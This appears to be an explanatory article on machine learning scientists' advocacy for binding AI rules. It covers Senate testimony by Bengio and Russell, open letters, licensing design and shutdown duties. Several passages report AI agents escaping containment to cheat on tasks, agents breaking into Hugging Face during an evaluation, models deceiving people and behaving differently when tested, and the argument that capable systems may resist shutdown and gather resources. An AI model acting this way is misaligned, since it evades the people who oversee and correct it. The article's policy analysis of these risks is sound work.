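# Machine learning scientists' testimony and advocacy for binding AI rules

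## Who are these scientists, and what do they believe about AI?

Since 2023, several prominent machine learning scientists have asked legislators to impose binding rules on the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties, unlike a voluntary commitment, which a company can drop. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire their abilities from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Nearly all current AI systems are based on it.

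The best-known advocates are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. All three backed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024. In 2025 they signed a call to prohibit AI that would far surpass people, at least until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

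### The advocates and their colleagues

Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, helped introduce backpropagation, the procedure by which most neural networks learn. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and backpropagation works out how much each connection contributed to an error so that training can adjust it. Oxford University's notice for Hinton's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) also credits his Toronto group with breakthroughs in speech recognition and object classification. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

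Until May 2023 Hinton was also a vice president at Google. He left partly because of his age, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He had long thought computer models were weaker than brains, but now he saw that many copies of one model can run at the same time and share what each one learns, which brains cannot do. He had once expected smarter-than-human AI to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did by the time DW published *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. In The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), Bengio said Hinton resigned because he was too loyal to speak out while at Google, though he could have done so.

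Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. He worked on attention, a technique that led to the transformer, the design behind large language models such as ChatGPT. He describes how he changed his mind about AI risk in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about losing control of AI, but thought the problem was far in the future. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, although its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. His estimate of the time left until human-level AI fell from "decades to centuries"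 to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio has since judged his earlier self more harshly, writing in an open letter to fellow researchers that he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He now chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by about 100 experts. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build a trustworthy form of advanced AI. Canada and Germany granted it CAN$300 million in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*.

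By 2023, Russell had already spent about a decade on the question of how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig and co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In written testimony invited by the Senate subcommittee, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) explained that engineers used to build AI from components they understood, while training now produces circuits with billions of adjustable parameters whose workings nobody can explain. Such systems can perform well and still be unreliable. His own group had found that an average player could beat Go programs rated far above the human champion by playing in an unusual but legal style.

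Researchers of equal standing disagree with all three. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta in 2023, considers the warnings of extinction overblown. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team and of the online course company Coursera, wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the deep learning boom, opposed SB 1047 because she expected it to damage academic and open research. The disagreement does not seem to have begun over how soon human-level AI might arrive. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told the Senate that LeCun also considered it plausible at the time within a few years to a couple of decades.

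### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Russell's standard example of failure is the algorithm that chooses what people see on social media. The company would like to show users things they value, but it cannot measure value directly, so it trains the algorithm to maximize clicks. The algorithm can get more clicks by finding items that suit each user. It can also do so by gradually changing users into people whose clicks are easier to predict, which nobody at the company wanted.

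How far this happens in practice is less certain than the example suggests. In his written testimony, Russell relied on theoretical analysis and simulations, and he acknowledged that outsiders cannot run large-scale tests because the companies do not give them access. In his spoken opening statement, published as *AI Regulation*, he left out this caveat and said that the algorithms had learned to manipulate users and polarize societies. The example is a sound account of how a badly chosen goal can misfire, but it is weaker as evidence about social media.

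Bengio compared setting a goal for an AI to drafting a contract. No contract can cover every circumstance, so a party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose, even if that party understands the purpose perfectly well. Greater intelligence therefore does not by itself cure misalignment. By September 2026 he had newer examples. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* he discussed AI agents, programs that act on their own, which had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks that developers had set them. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

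Incidents like these fall short of loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The usual argument for how this could happen starts with someone giving a capable system a goal. The system can hardly achieve the goal if it is switched off, and it can achieve more with money, computers and influence. Training that rewards success therefore favours behaviour that avoids shutdown and gathers resources, even if no one asked for either. Hinton made the same point in 2023 when he said, in Brown's report, that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". The *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, describes another route, in which organizations hand one decision after another to AI because their competitors do, until checking the results costs more than anyone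 will pay.

The danger grows with capability. Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are public. Open weights help researchers and small companies, but a developer cannot recall them, and users can easily remove the safeguards. Bengio noted that removing the safeguards from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 had taken little effort and a few hundred dollars.

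### What they agree on, and whether they think it soluble

Hinton, Bengio and Russell share the belief that no known method gives assurance that AI systems more capable than people will act as intended. Bengio wrote that nobody knows how to create advanced AI that "reliably follows the intent of its developers". Russell referred to a "current lack of understanding of how to control AGI systems", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," said Hinton (2024) in his Nobel *Banquet speech*. All three also co-wrote, with others, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024.

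This is a claim about missing evidence. A person can accept it and still think catastrophe is unlikely, or that somebody might find a method next year. Whether the claim holds depends on how much assurance one asks for. Russell's executive summary mentions "absolute certainty", a standard that no bridge or aircraft meets. Bengio asked for scientific evidence that a system is "sufficiently safe", a demand that could be written into law, and granted that perfect guarantees may never come.

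In 2023 there was little evidence for the other half of the claim, that AI systems might act against instructions. Bengio admitted then that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that no laboratory has reproduced. In February 2026, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models, and to models that increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Such recognition matters for assurance because a test is less useful if the model behaves differently when it detects one.

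Russell is the most confident that a solution exists. He told the senators, without giving a date, that researchers will eventually develop AI that is "provably safe and beneficial", and that governments can then require it. He wants the kind of analytic predictability that engineers expect of an autopilot. Today's language models are opaque networks that do not offer this, so his solution may well need a different sort of AI.

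Bengio considers alignment an unsolved research problem that deserves far more money and several competing approaches, including LawZero's. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable to him. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks yet offer "no convincing technical solutions".

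Hinton has been the least willing to guess. In 2023 he said he could not see "a path that guarantees safety" (Fortune, 2024). Yet in a Nobel Prize interview, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he called people crazy if they were sure that all will be fine or sure that AI will take over. More recently he has argued that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people even when it is much cleverer than they are, though he has not settled on a method. "We can still do that," he said in New York in 2026, but he thought hardly anyone was trying (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that language models are not beings at all, only programs trained to predict the language of beings. His objection weakens the idea of giving AI instincts more than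 it weakens the worry about control, because a program needs no inner life to break into a computer that its developers told it to leave alone.

### From disclosure to prohibition

The shared belief is compatible with different policies, and the scientists have at various times supported almost every kind proposed. The table lists the rules from mildest to strictest.

| Kind of rule | What a developer must do | When it acts |
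|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the government or the public what it is building, how it tests for danger and what has gone wrong | Mostly before harm |
| Audit | Let independent examiners check its systems and safety procedures | Before harm |
| Liability | Pay for harm that its system has caused; under strict liability, even if nobody proves fault | After harm |
| Licensing | Get a regulator's permission before it trains or deploys a system | Before harm |
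| Prohibition | Refrain from building a certain kind of system, for good or until stated conditions hold | Before harm |

This order is approximate. A small company might fear unlimited liability more than a licence application, and a licence that the regulator always grants amounts to little more than disclosure. But licensing has an important difference from the milder rules, which is that it can require the developer to prove its system is safe instead of requiring the regulator to prove it is dangerous.

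Rules that apply before harm occurs require someone to judge a danger that has not yet appeared, and they will sometimes block a harmless product. Rules that apply afterwards can rely on what happened. They also give companies a reason to prevent damage they expect to pay for, but only if a court can identify who is responsible and that party can afford to pay. Bengio conceded that reacting to problems as they arise often serves society well. He objected to this approach for AI because people usually discover a loophole in a system's goals when the system exploits it, and with a sufficiently powerful system they may not get a second chance. The argument is strong for loss of control and much weaker for problems such as a biased loan algorithm, where victims can sue and the developer can fix the fault.

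Some proposals fit neither description neatly. Russell asked that regulators remove from the market any system that breaks certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Regulators would act after a violation, but they could still do so before most of the harm occurs.

### The two open statements of 2023

Two public texts brought these views to a wide audience before the Senate hearing. The earlier was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to agree on safety protocols to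 make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Two days after the news broke, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on the market.

On the scale above, the pause was a short prohibition, voluntary at first. The letter also listed lasting measures that attracted much less notice: new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large computing facilities, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes.

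Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that more than 1,100 people, including Musk and Wozniak, had signed the open letter calling for an AI pause by 29 March 2023. The Decoder listed Bengio, Russell and Marcus among the researchers who signed. The total has since passed 31,000. These reports do not name Hinton, who was still at Google that March, among the signers. In May he told a technology conference that stopping AI development might be rational but that expecting it was naive, because companies and countries compete. He later signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, which is hard to reconcile with that remark unless he had come to think a ban was more feasible or the alternative was worse.

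The second text was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that the San Francisco nonprofit released on 30 May 2023. It states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it at its release. This time Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

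The sentence could unite them because it proposes no rule. A signature is good evidence that a person takes the risk of extinction seriously, but not that they would accept a licence, an audit or a ban. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center also noted that no leader from Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed.

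## What did Bengio and Russell ask the US Senate to do?

On 25 July 2023, eight weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Bengio and Russell testified under oath before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, alongside Amodei of Anthropic. Both professors asked for licences, independent testing and a federal agency for AI. Bengio also proposed bans on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe. Russell wanted regulators to take a system off the market if it broke certain rules, and he suggested computers that would not run software unless someone had shown it to be safe.

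Bengio and Russell had a receptive audience. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, called these unspecific and unenforceable. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he already had his own list of measures, including licences for companies engaged in high-risk development. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wanted Americans to be able to sue AI companies. No witness opposed regulation, so the premises behind the proposals went largely unchallenged.

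### Bengio's four factors

Bengio's written testimony first distinguishes what an AI system can do from what it is trying to achieve. One consequence is that a very capable system may pursue a badly stated goal. Bengio compared goals to incomplete contracts, and reminded the senators that this problem was the subject of the 2016 Nobel Prize in Economics. The other consequence is misuse. A user can replace a good goal with a bad one by changing the instructions, so a model that helps design medicines can also help design a chemical weapon.

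Bengio then named four conditions an AI system would need to do major harm: access, misalignment, raw intellectual power and scope of actions. He treated each as a point where governments could step in. He did not assign every measure on his list to a single condition, and several serve more than one.

Access concerns who may use or alter powerful systems, and under what supervision. Bengio wanted to require licences for companies and people working with highly capable systems, much as pilots must be vetted before flying passenger jets. Only licence holders could obtain the source code and trained weights of models above some level of competence. He recognised that this might concentrate power in a few corporations, so he wanted a substantial share of licence holders to be obliged to spread the benefits.

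On misalignment, Bengio asked developers to document their work and safety analysis before training, before deployment and during use, so that independent auditors could check both. He also proposed strict requirements or bans on developing highly advanced AI of kinds known to acquire goals that nobody gave them, until there is clear evidence of safety. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. This was a conditional prohibition, proposed two years before the call to prohibit superintelligence. He did not define "highly advanced", so it is unclear how much AI development the proposal would have stopped. Russell explained in his testimony that the last stage of ChatGPT's training was a form of reinforcement learning, so a broad reading of the proposal would have covered ChatGPT's successors.

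Bengio used "raw intellectual power" to mean how well a system understands the world and makes plans. It depends on algorithms, data and compute, the amount of computation used in training. He asked for registration of advanced models above an unspecified compute threshold and for records of the datasets used in training. The fourth factor, scope of actions, is the damage a system could do with the means it has. An AI that controls weapons can do more harm than one that controls a building's heating. He proposed limiting how far highly capable systems can act through the internet or other tools, and screening users' requests for signs of terrorism.

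Some of his measures would apply to people who have nothing to do with AI development. He wanted every social media and email account to belong to a person who had registered in person with identification, so that AI systems could not take over accounts in large numbers. He told the senators that this might sound drastic but was normal in banking. He did not discuss in his testimony how this could harm people who need to remain anonymous.

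Bengio also wanted criminal law to back the restrictions on systems with dangerous capabilities, and he wanted an international treaty with a supporting UN agency. Because he expected some people to break any rule, he asked for public money to develop defences against "rogue" AI in a network of secure, preferably nonprofit laboratories. He wanted the laboratories in several countries, partly because a democratic government that controlled a superhuman AI might stop being democratic. Under questioning, he said that the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He mentioned calculations but did not present them, and the figure is not in his written testimony, so it is best treated as a guess.

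### Russell's minimum rules

Russell acknowledged in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* that nobody yet knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that could lead to them. Regulators also couldn't prescribe a safe design, as they can for a standard nuclear reactor. He therefore proposed minimum requirements for all AI systems, though he noted that a system could meet all of them and still do harm.

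The groundwork would be licences for providers and a register of hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. Russell did not think this had to be burdensome. He wrote that about 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year, even though restaurants there need about ten kinds of permit.

His central demand was that providers immediately withdraw from the market any system that copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or gave guidance on biological or chemical weapons. The provider might also have to pay a fine. He cited recent examples of weapons guidance and defamation. In an experiment with students at MIT, chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how someone could produce them. ChatGPT had falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment and invented references to support the charge.

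Russell expected the threat of removal to redirect private money. He estimated investment in AGI start-ups at roughly $10 billion a month, far more than any government agency could spend on safety research. If a company risked having its product removed until it could show that a fault would never recur, it would have a strong reason to learn how the product works or to redesign it so that it could be understood. He anticipated the reply that language models have no notion of truth and cannot avoid such mistakes, and told the senators that this was "no excuse". But he had also written that training makes harmful answers less frequent without eliminating them. The rule against defamation would therefore have removed every leading chatbot if applied literally, and he did not specify an error rate that would allow a more tolerant version.

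Removal alone would also do little about a program that had already copied itself elsewhere. To address this, Russell borrowed a termination duty from 2018 guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. A provider would have to build in a demonstrably effective way to shut down the system and any copies or other active programs it had created, and use it if the system began to replicate, for example. Demonstrating that the mechanism works would be hard. Russell warned in the same testimony that more intelligent systems could deceive people and take steps to prevent interference, so a provider would have to test the mechanism against a system that might try to defeat it.

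He wanted a new agency with the power to make rules because Congress could not keep up by passing bills. The European Union had to add a section on language models to its AI Act because the drafters had not foreseen them.

None of this would stop people who ignore the law, and Russell considered it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. Advanced chips are easier to police because only a few producers can make them, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Computers now run any program they do not recognize as malicious, but Russell proposed that they run only programs they can establish are safe. At first, the hardware might check for a cryptographic signature, a code that only an authorized software producer can generate. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety for the hardware to verify, a technique that the computer scientist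 George Necula described in 1997.

Russell preferred proofs because they would make restrictive licensing authorities unnecessary. However, a proof of safety needs an exact definition of "safe", and he had said nobody could write one for existential risk. Signatures would be available sooner, but whoever controlled the signing keys could decide what software everyone else may run. He admitted that the change would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

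Unlike Bengio, who thought researchers could be close to a breakthrough, Russell doubted that more data and computing power alone would lead to AGI. He thought several conceptual advances were still missing and nobody could predict when they would come. He argued for acting early with a story from physics. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read about the speech and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but it is not evidence that AGI is near.

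### Where Amodei agreed and differed

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, accepted that long-term risks to humanity were "at least potentially real" and asked for mandatory safety tests that new models must pass before release. Such tests would restrict developers much as a licence would, though he did not use that word. He said that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". This was a notable concession from a chief executive, although a company that already ran such tests had less to lose from them than a new competitor.

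His priorities were different. He most wanted the senators to consider the risk of biological misuse within two to three years. Anthropic had spent six months studying this risk with biosecurity experts and had found that current models could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a weapon, "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from this to models that could fill in all the missing steps. He described the study only in outline and offered details in private, so readers of the public record cannot check the extrapolation. He considered loss of control too abstract for direct legislation and suggested approaching it through nearer risks that could serve as practice. Bengio, by contrast, thought there might be only a few chances to align superhuman AI correctly.

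Amodei also put more weight on national competition than Russell and Bengio did. His first recommendation was to secure the supply of chips and the storage of trained models, so that the United States would keep its lead. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month earlier, thought people had slightly overstated the threat from China, and Bengio wanted to agree on safety measures with China. Amodei suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, as overseer, but said he would accept a new body if it were set up quickly.

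### Which premise supports which demand?

Several of the demands would make sense even if alignment turned out to be easy. The table lists the premise from the witness's testimony that best supports each one.

| Demand | Witness | Supporting premise | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for work with highly capable systems | Bengio | AI gives non-experts and malicious people dangerous abilities | Misuse and negligence |
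| Registration above a compute threshold | Bengio | More compute produces more capable systems | Misuse and alignment |
| Independent audits | Bengio | Nobody can guarantee that a system will do what its designers intend | Alignment, also present bias |
| Bans on powerful systems not convincingly safe | Bengio | Correcting a superhuman system's goals after each failure could cause irreparable harm | Alignment |
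| Limits on acting through the internet | Bengio | A system that acts without a person in the loop can do more damage | Misuse and alignment |
| Licensing and registration | Russell | Other rules cannot work without them | Present harms |
| Removal from the market | Russell | Chatbots already defame people and give weapons advice | Misuse and present harms; alignment for self-replication |
| Termination duty | Russell | A capable system may resist interference | Alignment |
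| New agency | Russell | AI changes faster than Congress can legislate | All risks |
| Hardware that runs only safe software | Russell | Bad actors will deploy unsafe systems on purpose | Misuse |
| Mandatory tests before release | Amodei | Models may soon help many more people to make biological weapons | Misuse |

The case for licensing, the demand that drew most attention, depends much less on concerns about alignment than the case for the bans and the termination duty. Russell listed licensing under "current problems", and Bengio compared it to the vetting of pilots. But someone who believed that developers could readily make advanced systems do as intended would have little reason to ban a whole method of training.

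### What the senators asked

Many of the senators' questions were about election disinformation, musicians' livelihoods, Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for ChatGPT, and the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips. Russell answered "No" when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself.

All three witnesses supported a duty to report serious incidents. Blumenthal pointed out that AI companies had no such duty, whereas aviation has a public system for reporting accidents. Amodei saw no conflict between the duty and innovation, and Russell added that a regulator would need the reports before it could order a recall. Like Russell, Amodei favoured recalls in addition to tests, because testers would sometimes pass a system that later proved unsafe.

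Bengio and Amodei disagreed more subtly about the release of open-weight models. Bengio, who had supported open-source software throughout his career, wanted the government to define which models are dangerous and have them evaluated before release. He quoted Hinton, who had asked whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. The analogy assumes that the models are comparably dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Amodei said that the models released so far posed relatively limited risks, but that he was concerned about larger ones to come. He argued that a company that runs its own model can monitor it, change it or cut off a user, but loses all these powers once it publishes the weights.

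Blumenthal doubted that anyone would pause AI development during what he called a gold rush. Neither professor argued for a pause, though both had signed the open letter calling for one that March. Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell asked for a regulatory agency and the removal of systems that behave unacceptably. Bengio supported both and added that investment in safety should match spending on making AI more capable. Amodei chose testing and auditing.

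The subcommittee kept its record open for two weeks so that members could send written questions. The published volume of the July hearing lists no written answers from the three witnesses, so it contains no further detail on questions they had left open, such as where to set a compute threshold. The record of the subcommittee's May hearing on AI, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, does include replies from Gary Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery.

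### The statements of December 2023

Both men returned to the Senate on 6 December 2023 for a forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Their written statements are shorter than their July testimonies and firmer about who bears the burden of proof.

In July, Bengio asked for bans on systems that were not convincingly safe, but he did not clearly state who would have to show that they were safe. In December, his main recommendation was that the developer of a potentially catastrophic system must demonstrate that it will be safe before fully training it, and that the government should treat the system as unsafe until then. He argued that companies would have much less reason to invest in alignment research if officials had to find the faults themselves.

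The rule's timing is a difficulty because, as Bengio acknowledged in the same statement, people often do not know an advanced system's properties before somebody builds it. He proposed compute as a rough proxy for danger, with a threshold that regulators would adjust as technology improved. Regulators could use the threshold to decide which systems to examine, but developers would still need a way to prove anything about a model that does not yet exist. The phrase "full training" could allow evidence from a partly trained model, and Amodei had already suggested tests at regular checkpoints during training. Unless developers could use evidence of this kind, the rule would prohibit the largest models until the science improved.

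Bengio also proposed an off-switch that the regulator could trigger and the developer could not reverse. In response to people who say a company could simply unplug a dangerous AI, he argued that the company might be unscrupulous or might be earning too much from the system to turn it off. He wanted a regulator, not a chief executive, to decide whether a company may publish the weights of a powerful frontier model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced reporting requirements for models trained with very large amounts of compute. Bengio welcomed it as a first step but noted that it imposed no controls.

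Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, argued mainly that developers must rigorously demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe before release. He had presented this principle in July as the general basis of safety regulation, but the specific rules he proposed at that time mostly punished bad behaviour after it occurred. In the written statement, he asked for proof in advance that a system would not cross certain "red lines", including self-replication, breaking into computers, disclosing classified information and defaming real people. He still considered "safe" too poorly defined to be a legal requirement on its own.

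Russell's rule requires the developer to provide its proof at release, while Bengio's requires it earlier, before full training. The earlier deadline matters if a system could escape or cause damage while still in the laboratory, but it also means the developer must provide evidence when the least is available.

Russell proposed extending the termination duty to open-source systems. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that a regulator could use to shut it down. Users who can remove a model's safeguards could presumably remove the shutdown code too. The requirement would probably work only on hardware that blocked altered copies from running, so it depends on his most ambitious proposal.

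### Bengio before the Canadian Parliament

In his July testimony, Bengio recommended a Canadian bill to the senators as a model. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a larger bill called C-27, would have set broad objectives in the statute and left the government to define detailed duties in regulations, which it could revise as the technology changed. Bengio discussed the bill with the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 5 February 2024 (*Evidence, Number 108*, 2024).

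Bengio urged Parliament to pass AIDA soon, with amendments. Other experts had told the committee that the government should withdraw the bill and redraft it, or consult the public first, according to Tech Newsday's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament* (2024). Under the design that Bengio admired, Parliament would have voted before anyone knew the detailed rules, but he evidently thought delay was worse. Asked about Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, which he had signed, he replied that such codes are "useful to get off the ground quickly" but come without a guarantee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

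Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is ‘unfortunate’* that by September 2024 Bengio expected the bill to fail. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Bengio has since testified to a Senate of Canada committee studying the effects of AI, and to members of the House elected in 2025. One of those members, Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois, asked how Parliament could make the public take the risks more seriously. According to openparliament.ca, Bengio began his answer with the need for better general education.

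## How would licensing of advanced AI work?

Bengio and Russell asked the Senate in 2023 to require licences for advanced AI, but neither described what an applicant would submit or how a regulator would decide. Two papers supply much of the missing detail. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described how a government could license the most capable models, and Bengio cited it in his testimony. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

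The other paper is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 22 others. An early version came out in October 2023. In TIME's *AI Experts Call For Policy Action to Avoid Extreme Risks*, Russell said the paper was a response to governments, which had accepted that the risks were real and were asking AI researchers what to do.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work and might be excessive for the models of 2023. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as those that could escape human control. This demand was more conditional than the one Bengio had made to the senators. Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed a licensing regime, but in October 2026 the United States still had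 none for frontier AI, as Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* pointed out.

### One training run, from application to withdrawal

Suppose a company plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so the run would need about 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

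President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the legal publication Lawfare, no developer had yet used that much computing power. If a licensing law had the same threshold, a company would know before it started training that it needed permission, which is the main advantage of a compute threshold. California's SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act also used compute thresholds.

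Bengio and colleagues preferred rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. A law could use both compute and capabilities as triggers, with compute determining which developers must apply for a license and test results determining the conditions they must meet. Anderljung and colleagues suggested compute only as an initial way to identify relevant models, and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation.

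The company might need up to three licences. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished development from deployment, and noted that a government could license either the activity or the organization doing it. The table sorts their suggested requirements by these distinctions.

| Licence | What it permits | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Working on frontier models at all | Protection of its models against theft, and a register of risks and incidents |
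| Training run | Training one particular model | An assessment of the risks before the run, and tests while it is under way |
| Deployment | Releasing the finished model widely | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside scrutiny and suitable safeguards |

A licence required only for deployment would resemble the approval of a new drug. It would not cover the period before the company applied, when someone could steal the model or the company could use it internally. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered a development licence a useful addition if models could cause large-scale harm.

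Events in 2026 support the case for licensing advanced AI before public release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when a rule about public release would not have applied. In October, some 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, and for developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* describes independent oversight rather than licences, though a government could easily make such standards a condition of a training licence. LeCun did not sign, and has attributed the incidents mainly to engineering failures.

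To obtain its licences, the company would write a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bengio and colleagues wanted it to consist of claims that evidence could disprove. The company might claim, for example, that its model does not help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Testers could check this by comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet. The comparison matters because Anderljung and colleagues would call an ability dangerous only if the model adds significantly to what people can already do without it.

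The company would also have to show that the model reliably does what its users and developer intend. It could test partly trained copies of the model before continuing the training. Bengio and colleagues wanted outside auditors to have access from the start of development, including to the model's internal workings. Auditors should also be able to fine-tune the model (train it a little further), because it may then comply with dangerous requests it had refused.

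The regulator would then decide on deployment. Anderljung and colleagues suggested four possible outcomes:

- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, the company may release the model without special restrictions.
- If the tests find no severe risk but leave considerable doubt, the company may release it under close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, with limits on who can receive the weights.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the company must add safeguards, such as checking users' identities or restricting fine-tuning. An example is an assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them.
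- If the company cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it may not release the model. It should protect the model from theft and consider deleting it.

Suppose the imagined model falls under the second outcome. After release, the company might repeat a shorter risk assessment every three months, because users discover new abilities and developers find new ways to improve existing models. If the results worsened, the company would have to add restrictions. If it repeatedly ignored the regulator's instructions, the regulator could revoke its licence, as financial regulators can with banks.

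An American company could challenge that decision in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. The law would need to settle this before any developer spends a large sum on training.

### The missing safety criterion

All of these decisions require someone to decide how much danger is too much. Russell conceded to the senators that nobody could write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk. A ban on all large models would block many harmless ones along with the dangerous ones, while a narrower rule might let a dangerous one through.

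Anderljung and colleagues did not know where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities." *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warned that regulators would apply such terms inconsistently without clear guidance, and that in some cases it may be impossible to turn them into a workable test.

Russell's answer was his list of minimum requirements, which he called "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. If a system fails one of them, for example by copying itself onto other computers, that is a good reason to refuse or revoke its licence. Meeting them all is not enough reason to grant one, because the system may still be dangerous.

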